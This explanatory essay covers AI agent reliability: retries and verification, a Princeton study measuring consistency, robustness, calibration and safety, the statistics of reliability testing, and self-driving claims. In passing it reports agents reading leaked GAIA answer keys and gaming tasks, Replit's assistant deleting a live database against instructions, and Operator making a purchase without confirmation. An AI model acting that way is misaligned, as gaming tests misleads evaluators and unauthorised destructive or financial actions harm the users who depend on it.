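Karpathy's rule may be too pessimistic for tasks where an agent can try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, attempts are independent, and a perfect check catches every wrong answer. An agent that can try up to three times will succeed 99.9% of the time. Because the first attempt is usually right, the agent needs only 1.11 attempts on average, so the two extra nines of reliability take 11% more attempts, plus the work of checking.

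Checking after every step is better still. An agent with 99% success per step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, so it would need up to 11 attempts at the whole task for a 99% chance of success. If it can check each step and try it up to three times, it will complete the task about 99.99% of the time and repeat only about one step in a hundred.

When work can be checked only at the end, long tasks quickly become expensive. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of agent costs, compares the cost per success for agents and people. In Ord's original model, an agent succeeds one time in 16 on a task four times as long as its 50% horizon. If failed attempts run to the end, each success costs 32 times as much as it would at the horizon, while a person would charge about four times as much.

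Retries also do little for tasks on which an agent always fails. With a perfect check to pick out any successful attempt, eight attempts would raise GPT-5's success rate on tasks near its horizon from 50% to 67%. More attempts would not raise it further, because GPT-5 fails a third of those tasks every time. Improving on that requires changing the model, the tools or the instructions.

The check also limits reliability. If 90% of attempts are right, and the check accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong ones, about 98.9% of accepted answers will be right, however many times the agent retries. Raising that to about 99.9% without improving the attempts requires a check that catches 99 out of 100 wrong answers.

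Mathematicians have excellent checks in programs such as Lean, while programmers have compilers and tests, which are useful but miss many errors. Marcus attributes much of AI's recent progress to tools like these, including programs that run and verify code, more than to larger models. He means this as a criticism of language models, but a user who needs working code has no reason to care which part of the system made it reliable.

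There is often no good way to check work that depends on judgement. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so using one model to check another's reasoning may not help much. If both models misunderstand something in the same way, the second will approve the first one's mistake. Other checks come too late. For example, a scientist may have to spend a year on a research direction to learn whether it was a good choice.

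An agent also can't retry an action it can't undo. Invoice software can redo a calculation as many times as it needs to before it sends the money, but a self-driving car that misjudges a gap in traffic may not get a second attempt.

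## Do AI agents become more reliable as they become more capable?

A firm that can't take back a wrong payment needs to know how often its software makes one and which payments are likely to be wrong. Without the second, a clerk will have to check them all. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether an agent's errors can be predicted, along with other aspects of reliability, separately from its success rate, which they call accuracy. They found that agents had become far more accurate in two years but only slightly more reliable.

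The researchers, all at Princeton University, released a draft in February 2026. The final version, for the International Conference on Machine Learning, adds newer models and corrects one formula.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failing for a set time under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this for AI agents, because people haven't agreed on what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will face or what the conditions are. They instead chose four concerns that recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power and other industries: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They divided these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

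| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether the runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether the runs cost similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy remains when tools time out or return errors |
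| | Environment | How much remains when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompts | How much remains when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence |
| | Discrimination | The chance that the agent is more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong |
| | Brier score | How close its confidence on each task is to the actual result |
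| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when it does break one |

For outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and calculate the share of runs that succeed, *p*. The task's score is

(2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. Prompt robustness is a ratio,

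accuracy with reworded instructions / accuracy with the original instructions

with a maximum of 1. The Brier score is

1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

where *c* is the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Suppose an airline's agent handles three requests, five times each. It succeeds all five times on the first, four times on the second and twice on the third. Its accuracy is 11 out of 15, or 73%. The requests score 1, 0.36 and 0.04 for outcome consistency, an average of 0.47. If the customers reword their requests and the agent succeeds 8 times out of 15, its prompt robustness is 8/11, or 0.73. Suppose the agent then handles each request once and gets the first two right and the third wrong. If it reported 90% confidence every time, its Brier score is 0.72. If it had reported 30% on the third, its score would have been 0.96.

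The researchers average consistency, robustness and predictability with equal weights to get a single figure, using only the Brier score for predictability. They report safety separately.

### The faulty consistency formula

The February draft used a different formula for outcome consistency. It divided the variance of a task's results by *p*(1 − *p*), then subtracted the answer from 1. The aim was to remove the effect of the success rate. But when every result is a pass or a fail, the sample variance of *K* runs is always

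*K*/(*K* − 1) × *p*(1 − *p*)

so *p*(1 − *p*) cancels out. With five runs, the ratio is 1.25 whether the agent succeeded once or four times. Subtracting it from 1 gives −0.25, which the researchers' software changed to 0. Only tasks on which all the runs agreed scored 1, so the agent's score was simply the share of such tasks. The airline agent above would have scored 0.33.

Four readers independently reported the problem. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard of the results, the researchers attribute it to their use of sample variance, which is slightly larger than the observed variance. That explanation is incomplete, because with the observed variance the ratio would be exactly 1 and every task with both passes and failures would still score 0. The new formula works because it divides by 0.25, the largest variance that pass-or-fail results can have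 at any success rate.

The draft's outcome consistency scores ranged from 30% to 75%. With the new formula, the averages over both benchmarks range from 55% to 87%, though new models and other fixes also contributed.

But the new formula no longer removes the effect of the success rate. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task would score about 0.04 over many runs, while one with a 90% chance would score 0.64. An agent that almost always fails can also score well, because its results are consistent.

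### How the researchers tested the agents

The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions may require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several facts, and people answer over 90% of them correctly. The study used 165 of these questions and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the 24 with known errors.

The draft covered 14 models from early 2024 to late 2025. The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the latest from May 2026. Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reworded each task five ways in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, the researchers injected faults into 20% of the agent's tool calls, or changed details such as date formats and data field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from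 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records for broken rules.

In *New Paper*, a post about the draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they chose the measures before running the experiments so that their expectations couldn't influence the choice. After the draft came out, they found that agents could get at GAIA's answers. The folder that held a question's files also contained the answer, file names revealed the benchmark, and some agents went straight to websites with copies of the answer key. They blocked these routes for the final version.

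### What improved and what didn't

Averaged over both benchmarks, the agents' accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, but their overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The six most accurate agents were also the six most reliable.

A comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 from December 2025 (in its basic setting) and GPT-5.5 from April 2026, shows where the gains came from. The figures come from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and two other pages, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

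| Measure | GPT-5.2 on GAIA | GPT-5.5 on GAIA | GPT-5.2 on τ-bench | GPT-5.5 on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Fault robustness | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

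On GAIA, accuracy almost doubled, from 33% to 63%, while outcome consistency hardly changed. The consistency scores are fairly comparable because the two accuracies are about equally far from 50%, where the formula allows the most inconsistency. Over half of the rise in overall reliability came from better handling of tool faults, which GPT-5.2 had handled unusually badly. The researchers say GPT-5.5 was no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessors, but this describes its consistency better than its overall reliability score.

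Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. This makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

On GAIA, 13 of the 15 agents kept at least 97% of their accuracy when the researchers injected faults. Rewording the prompts did more damage, and prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. This seems odd, since a broken tool should be harder to handle than a change in wording.

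This may be partly because the fault test was mild. In Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would reach the agent, so about 2% of calls would fail rather than 20%. The agent would see a fault in about one in five ten-call tasks.

The rewording test may have been too harsh in places. One printed example changes a passenger with three *checked* bags into a passenger with three bags in total, and an airline might charge those two passengers different amounts. That example comes from a stronger rewording setting than the one used for the main results. If the rewordings behind the main results contain similar errors, some of the agents' "failures" were correct answers to a changed request.

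**Confidence.** Calibration has clearly improved. Older models often reported high confidence on tasks they then failed. Newer models, especially Anthropic's, report confidence closer to their actual success rates. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench. On GAIA, the draft found that it had mostly got worse, while the final version finds little noticeable improvement and a decline in some recent models. The most accurate agent on GAIA got 79.2% of answers right but scored 0.57 for discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5.

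An agent can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly between its right and wrong answers. One that gets 80% of tasks right and reports 80% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check. The report *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* found that the model led several benchmarks but had trouble distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

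Small models were often as consistent as large ones. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, had an accuracy of only 12.9% but scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, the same as the benchmark's most accurate agent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. That may be true of their actions, but Haiku's high score for outcomes is more simply explained by the fact that it failed most of the tasks every time.

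### Why safety is kept out of the average

The researchers calculate a combined safety score as

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations)

where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99% of tasks and does the worst possible harm in the other 1% scores 0.99. Averaging this figure with the other dimensions would raise the agent's overall reliability, although no sensible firm would use it. The researchers therefore treat safety as a condition that an agent has to meet whatever its other scores are.

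This choice also leaves out rule compliance, the dimension that improved most. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of tasks, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5 did so in 6%, about a tenth as often. Incorrect charges and refunds are still the most common violations. When GPT-5.5 broke a rule, the average severity was 0.6, between medium and high. GPT-5.2 had broken rules slightly less often than GPT-5.5, so nearly all the improvement came before December 2025.

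The severity ratings are uncertain because GPT-4o made them, and it is older and weaker than many of the models it was judging.

### Would these measures have caught real failures?

Rabanser and colleagues apply their measures to three incidents. In 2025, an AI assistant from the programming company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. That same year, Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, spent $31 on a dozen eggs without the user's confirmation. In 2024, journalists found that New York City's chatbot was giving businesses illegal advice.

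For Replit, the researchers say a test of harm severity would have revealed irreversible failures, and rewording the instructions would have shown whether the ban on deleting the database held. For Operator, they suggest checking whether the agent followed the rule about confirming purchases, and looking for runs in which it skipped that step. For the chatbot, measuring calibration would have shown that it was too confident about the law, and asking the same question repeatedly would have shown whether it gave different people different answers.

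They conclude that systematic testing could have identified each weakness before release. This is plausible, but they didn't test the three systems, and it is easier to choose the right measure once the failure is known. For example, a chatbot that gives everyone the same illegal advice would get a perfect score for consistency. A test also has to include the dangerous situation. Almost every agent complied with the rules in at least 98% of GAIA tasks, but GAIA gives agents no customer database to delete, so the result is little evidence of what the same agents would do with access to Replit's database.

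The measures are more useful as a guide to what to test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has one section on avoiding accidental data destruction, the kind of failure seen at Replit, and another on asking users for confirmation, which Operator failed to do.

### How well the conclusion holds up

The gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on their scales. Even weak agents score about 0.7 on reliability, so it can't rise by 40 points as accuracy can. A fairer comparison is how much of the remaining shortfall each new model removes. On τ-bench's customer service tasks, GPT-5.5 cut GPT-5.2's failure rate by 48% (from 39.7% to 20.5%) and its reliability shortfall by nearly as much, 42% (from 0.19 to 0.11). On GAIA's open-ended questions, it cut failures by 44% but the reliability shortfall by only 25%.

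The equal weights also make agents look more alike, because most of them score close to the maximum on robustness. Without robustness, the gap between the best and worst overall scores widens from 0.18 to about 0.25.

A different problem makes reliability seem to improve more than it did. The researchers intended their measures to be independent of accuracy, but the predictability score, which is based on the Brier score, isn't. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence on every task. If its accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, its predictability score nearly triples, from 0.28 to 0.82, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong. Outcome consistency also rises with accuracy in good agents, so some of the measured gain in reliability is the gain in accuracy counted again.

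The newer models may have varied more partly because they ran with more randomness, which further weakens the comparison with older models. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't allow this, so they ran with their usual settings. Only one of the five models from 2024 was a reasoning model, compared with five of the ten later ones.

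The harness may matter even more, and the study used only one for each benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33% in the general-purpose harness the study used for GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. It scored 78% in Anthropic's Claude Code, and the test cost $87 instead of $127, according to the page *Claude Opus 4.5*. After correcting some grading errors by hand, the Princeton group declared on its *HAL* leaderboard that the benchmark was solved. A harness that can more than double a model's accuracy could easily change its consistency too. The researchers plan to repeat the reliability tests with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

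The study covers ordinary variation and accidental faults, but not deliberate attacks. The agents it tested could have a hidden weakness like that of KataGo, which looked superhuman until someone trained an opponent to beat it. The study also includes no model released after May 2026, so it leaves out the agent that completed 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Even if reliability has lagged, it may soon catch up. Rabanser and colleagues don't expect their trend to continue in a straight line, which would make agents perfectly reliable in three years, because like Karpathy they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the last. They accept that very high accuracy could make their other measures unimportant, but put the threshold for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent that gets 90% of tasks right and fails unpredictably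 on the rest can still be a good assistant to someone who checks its work.

The τ-bench results show the clearest progress but are the hardest to interpret, because they come from 26 tasks and each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The rise in outcome consistency from 0.80 to 0.83 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 could come from a single task that GPT-5.2 completed about half the time and GPT-5.5 completed every time.

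## How much testing does it take to establish a level of reliability?

Twenty-six tasks are too few to show that one agent is slightly more reliable than another. The number needed depends mostly on the level of reliability being tested, and it grows tenfold with each additional nine. The simplest case is a test that a system completes without any failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose the invoice software pays all 300 test invoices correctly. Its failure rate may still be one in a thousand, because software that fails that often would get through 300 invoices without an error 74% of the time. A failure rate of one in twenty is very unlikely, since the chance of 300 correct payments would then be about one in five million. An error-free test can therefore rule out high failure rates but not low ones, and the more trials it includes, the lower the rates it can rule out.

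If each trial fails with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually put the boundary at the failure rate that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

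*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. After *n* independent trials with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For the 300 invoices, that means below about 1%. The 95% means that if the failure rate were really 1% or higher, at most about one in twenty 300-invoice tests would have no failures.

If one trial fails, the tester has to use the chance of at most one failure in *n* trials, (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, where *p* is the failure rate. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 4.7/*n*, so the test has to be almost 60% longer than one with no failures to support the same claim.

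| Success rate to establish | Trials, if none fails | Trials, if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

The tester has to choose the number of trials in advance. Software with a 98% success rate would pay all 299 invoices in a test correctly only about once in 400 tests. But a developer who restarted the count after every error would get 299 correct payments in a row after about 21,000 invoices on average, and could then publish that run.

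Even good software often fails these tests. A program with a true success rate of 99.5% would get through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. A developer who wants to establish 99% reliability therefore needs either a program much more reliable than 99.5% or a much longer test that allows some failures.

### A perfect score on 200 tasks

By the rule of three, an agent that passes all 200 tasks of a benchmark has a failure rate below about 1.5% on tasks of that kind. The score supports a claim of 98% reliability but not 99%. If the agent fails one task, it scores 99.5%, but the test only establishes a success rate above about 97.6%.

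Such a test also can't separate two very good agents. If one passes all 200 tasks and another fails three, they may still be equally reliable. When two equally reliable agents have three failures between them, all three will belong to the same agent about a quarter of the time. Running every task eight times wouldn't help much, because agents often pass or fail the same task every time, so the 1,600 results wouldn't be independent.

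Mistakes in the answer key limit the score an agent can get, and adding more tasks won't raise that limit. If the key is wrong on 2% of tasks, a perfect agent will score 98% whether there are 200 tasks or 20,000. Researchers can raise the limit by checking every failed task by hand. But if they check only the failures, they will miss wrong answers that the key accepts, so their corrections can only raise the score.

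Such mistakes are common even in careful work. When METR revised its set of 170 tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, an agent could game the task, or the scoring had errors.

### METR's margins of error

The same arithmetic helps explain why METR publishes no 99% time horizons. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, nearly the same as the 299 in the table above. Without that diversity, the set might lack the kind of task that agents fail in real use. The share of tasks with errors would also have to be far below 1%. If those errors capped every model's success rate at 98%, no model could reach 99% on tasks of any length, and METR would have to report every 99% horizon as zero.

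METR's revised set has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. Even an agent that passed all of them would have established only that its success rate on work of that length is at least about 91%.

The 50% horizons are imprecise too. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With the larger set of tasks, the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes and the interval narrowed to about 3 to 12 hours. Understanding AI reports that METR estimated 12 hours for the later Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

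METR gets these intervals by repeating the calculation on random selections from its own tasks and results, so a wide interval means that the estimate depends heavily on which tasks are in the set. METR reports that leaving out the tasks it has made public cuts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. If the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have *fallen* to 9 hours, because the curve would have been steeper.

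The intervals also leave out uncertainty in the human times. When the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) included it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error in the times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of how quickly agents are improving than of what a particular agent can do.

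### The RAND calculation for driving

Rates of death on the road are so low that the numbers become far larger. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In the United States, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that people drove in 2013. The Technium's *The March of Nines* counts this as eight nines per mile. (The number of nines depends on the unit. For each ten-mile trip, the same death rate gives about seven.)

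Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. This distance is 3 divided by the death rate per mile for human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in the previous six years.

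Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle parts. At that level, the required test distance would fall to about 64 million miles, but a car with the same fatality rate as human drivers would pass the test half the time.

Showing that cars are safer than people takes much longer, because the test has to include enough deaths to tell two similar rates apart. The number of miles is

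*n* = *λ* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*λ*₀ − *λ*))²

where *λ*₀ is the human death rate per mile and *λ* is the car's. The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer at 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the car's death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, the test takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of 100 cars. If it is 5% lower, the test takes 215 billion miles and nearly 10,000 years. Large improvements are easier to show. By the same formula, a car with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles.

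Less serious events are more frequent, so testers can measure their rates much sooner.

| What the cars have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
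| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known. That rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, partly because cars had improved.

The calculation has a narrow scope. In a mailing-list message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini defended RAND's conclusion for cases where distance driven is the only evidence and neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

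### The limits of testing software

Strigini helped establish a more general version of this result in 1993, when two papers examined software for aircraft and other dangerous machinery. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once every 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. A laboratory running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see a single failure.

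Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether engineers could instead fix bugs and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. They used data on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they removed six. If that trend had continued, the program would have reached the target after 23 bugs. But at ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years to find.

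Software that acts rarely and runs quickly is an exception. If it receives one input a day in use, and testing that input takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to about 16 months. Computing has also become cheaper since 1993. Ten million copies could run for a total of 10 billion hours in about six weeks, but their developer would still need 10 billion hours of realistic inputs and a way to tell whether each output was right.

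Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what someone should believe after a clean test. For an observer who knows nothing else about a system that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If an observer knows only that a system has run for a certain time without failure, it has an even chance of running that long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another million is about 0.1%. Knowledge of how engineers designed the system can improve these odds. But the observer can reasonably expect a million hours after a 1,000-hour test only if they had good reason to expect nearly that much before the test.

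Neither paper claimed that extremely reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. But people could know this only after long use of many switches, and a large outage in January 1990 interrupted the record.

Safety rules have adapted to these limits in different ways. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that extreme reliability is hard to show that way. Aviation authorities required good engineering practice instead of setting a numerical limit for software errors. British nuclear guidelines told designers never to assume that software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A laboratory can test that figure with about 30,000 failure-free trials.

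### When the sums don't apply

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use, so 3,000 error-free payments of standard invoices don't establish how reliably a system handles handwritten ones. Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that the same operating system is much more reliable at one site than at another.

METR points out that developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, so a model may do better on benchmarks made of such tasks than on similar work without a grader. Results also transfer poorly between fields. METR found that time horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because the models saw the screen poorly.

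When failures tend to occur together, a test has fewer independent trials than cases. If the software handles each supplier's invoices either always correctly or always wrongly, 3,000 invoices from ten suppliers amount to only ten trials, and ten trials without a failure don't establish 75% reliability. METR allows for this by grouping similar tasks into about 80 families and giving less weight to each task in a large family.

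Shared failures also undermine backup systems. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every decision, and each is wrong on one input in a million. If their errors were independent, two would be wrong together about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether errors are independent by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. One explanation is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Three copies of the same AI model would probably share even more errors.

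Finally, the software may change during the test. A firm that pays 1,000 invoices a month needs two and a half years to collect 30,000 results, and its supplier may update the program every month. Strictly, each update restarts the count, because a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. AI systems change especially quickly. OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Few people would still have been using the March agents by the end of a long test.

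### Evidence besides clean trials

Counting minor failures is the alternative that requires the least testing. Driving 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that Kalra and Paddock's cars match the human crash rate. For this reason, comparisons of Waymo's taxis with human drivers rely mostly on injuries and other crashes. But minor failures can be used to estimate serious ones only if the ratio between them is known. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. A car that crashed half as often, but whose crashes were four times as likely to kill, would double the death rate. Differences in reporting can also distort the comparison. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported human crashes per 100 million miles but an estimated total of 382, so a company that recorded every crash could appear to have twice the crash rate of equally safe human drivers.

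Simulation lets developers repeat dangerous situations thousands of times without hurting anyone, but its results apply to the simulated world. If no simulated child ever runs out from between parked cars, a billion simulated miles provide no evidence about that danger. Engineers can check the simulator's predictions against real crashes, but only for kinds of crash that have happened often enough.

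Engineers can also prove that part of a system is correct. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance about software for small, well-understood problems, but knew of no such problem yet. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries have brought that kind of assurance closer. Nobody can write a full specification for an AI model that reads invoices, but a programmer could prove that a small program around it blocks every payment to an unapproved account. Littlewood and Strigini recommend separating safety functions in this way. The model could still pay an approved supplier too much.

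A model's error rate can be multiplied by the rate at which another check misses errors only if the two fail independently. If the invoice software makes one error in 100, and a clerk misses one error in 100, independent failures would lead to one wrong payment in 10,000. But the invoices that confuse the software may be the illegible ones, which also confuse the clerk. If the clerk misses a fifth of the software's errors, one payment in 500 will be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses that found accidents improbable enough for a system to operate have often been wrong.

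The remaining approach is to release a system in stages and watch it closely. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, applied to cases instead of hours, gives a rough guide to the size of each stage. A system that has handled 1,000 cases without a serious failure has an even chance of handling the next 1,000 without one, but only about a 1% chance of handling the next 100,000. A cautious developer would therefore make each stage no larger than all the previous ones combined.

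Utah's acne pilot grows faster than that, from 100 patients in the first stage to another 400 in the next. After a perfect first stage, it would have a 20% chance of completing the next one without a serious error, according to the formula. This may be acceptable, since doctors still review every prescription and the likely side effects are mild. The evidence on rarer events will be much weaker. A perfect record on five patients who shouldn't get the drug would be consistent with missing up to 45% of such patients.

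Monitoring works only if someone notices the failures. A firm will probably hear from a supplier it hasn't paid, but perhaps not from one it has paid twice. Some harms take years to appear, and by then the system may have gone through several more stages of release. Staged release also exposes the first users to a risk nobody has measured. Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies in which developers, insurers, governments and consumers share the liability, because people have to use self-driving cars before anyone can learn their death rate.

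## Is driving solved?

Thousands of self-driving cars now carry passengers. Elon Musk says driving is essentially solved. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, says getting a demonstration to work is about 1% of the job.

### Four decades of demonstrations

In his essay on time scales, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car built by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns driving itself on a motorway near Munich. Twenty years later DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars through a mock town. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course.

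Google began its own project in 2009, when about a dozen engineers fitted sensors to a Prius, according to the University of Michigan's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses "prescience and patience"* (2025). They aimed to drive 100,000 miles autonomously and to complete ten 100-mile routes without human intervention. Buteau's *Lessons from Dmitri Dolgov* (2026) reports that they met both goals within 18 months, and that one of the project's cars completed a ride without a human driver in 2015. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

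Dolgov gave his estimate of 1% in a talk for the start-up investor Y Combinator. Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, a summary of the talk, gives the figure as 1% "at best" and the time from demonstration to product as about 15 years. The figure looks too low as a share of the time, since 18 months is roughly a tenth of the total, but more reasonable as a share of the labour. A dozen engineers working for 18 months do 18 person-years of work, and a staff of a thousand would do a hundred times as much in less than two years.

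Dolgov also thinks each further nine of reliability takes about ten times the effort of the last, a much harsher rule than Karpathy's, under which every nine takes the same effort. If the first nine takes one unit of work, the second takes ten and the third a hundred, so the first is just under 1% of the total. He has a commercial reason to stress the difficulty, because Waymo has done more of this work than its American rivals. But Waymo's history supports his view, since the company needed another ten years to get from its ten routes to a public service in one metropolitan area.

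### Musk's claims and Tesla's cars

Musk has called driving solved at least three times in ten years.

| Date | Musk's claim | What Tesla ran without a person in the car |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Autonomous driving is "a solved problem", and full autonomy is less than two years away | Nothing; drivers had to watch the road |
| December 2025 | Driving without supervision is "pretty much solved" | Reportedly some test cars in Austin, but no rides for paying customers |
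| January 2026 | Self-driving cars are "essentially a solved problem" | A few taxis in Austin, which began carrying passengers this way on the day he spoke |

The 2016 claim was wrong by any of the three standards. Even Tesla's demonstration video came four months later.

By December 2025 Tesla had a taxi service in Austin, with an employee in the front passenger seat. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) puts the original fleet at 30 cars and says Tesla had reported at least seven accidents by October. In October Musk said the Austin fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year. In November he said it would double, which would make 60. He had also wanted to be operating in six more cities, including Phoenix and Miami, by the end of 2025, but Tesla wasn't carrying taxi passengers in any of them.

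So the claim at Davos in January 2026 coincided with a real demonstration, though only by a few cars in one city. To test a broader claim, outsiders would need to know how many Teslas carry the public without a supervisor in the car, how far those cars drive and how often they crash. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American research institute funded by car insurers, notes that companies don't have to report their driverless mileage and that only Waymo volunteers it.

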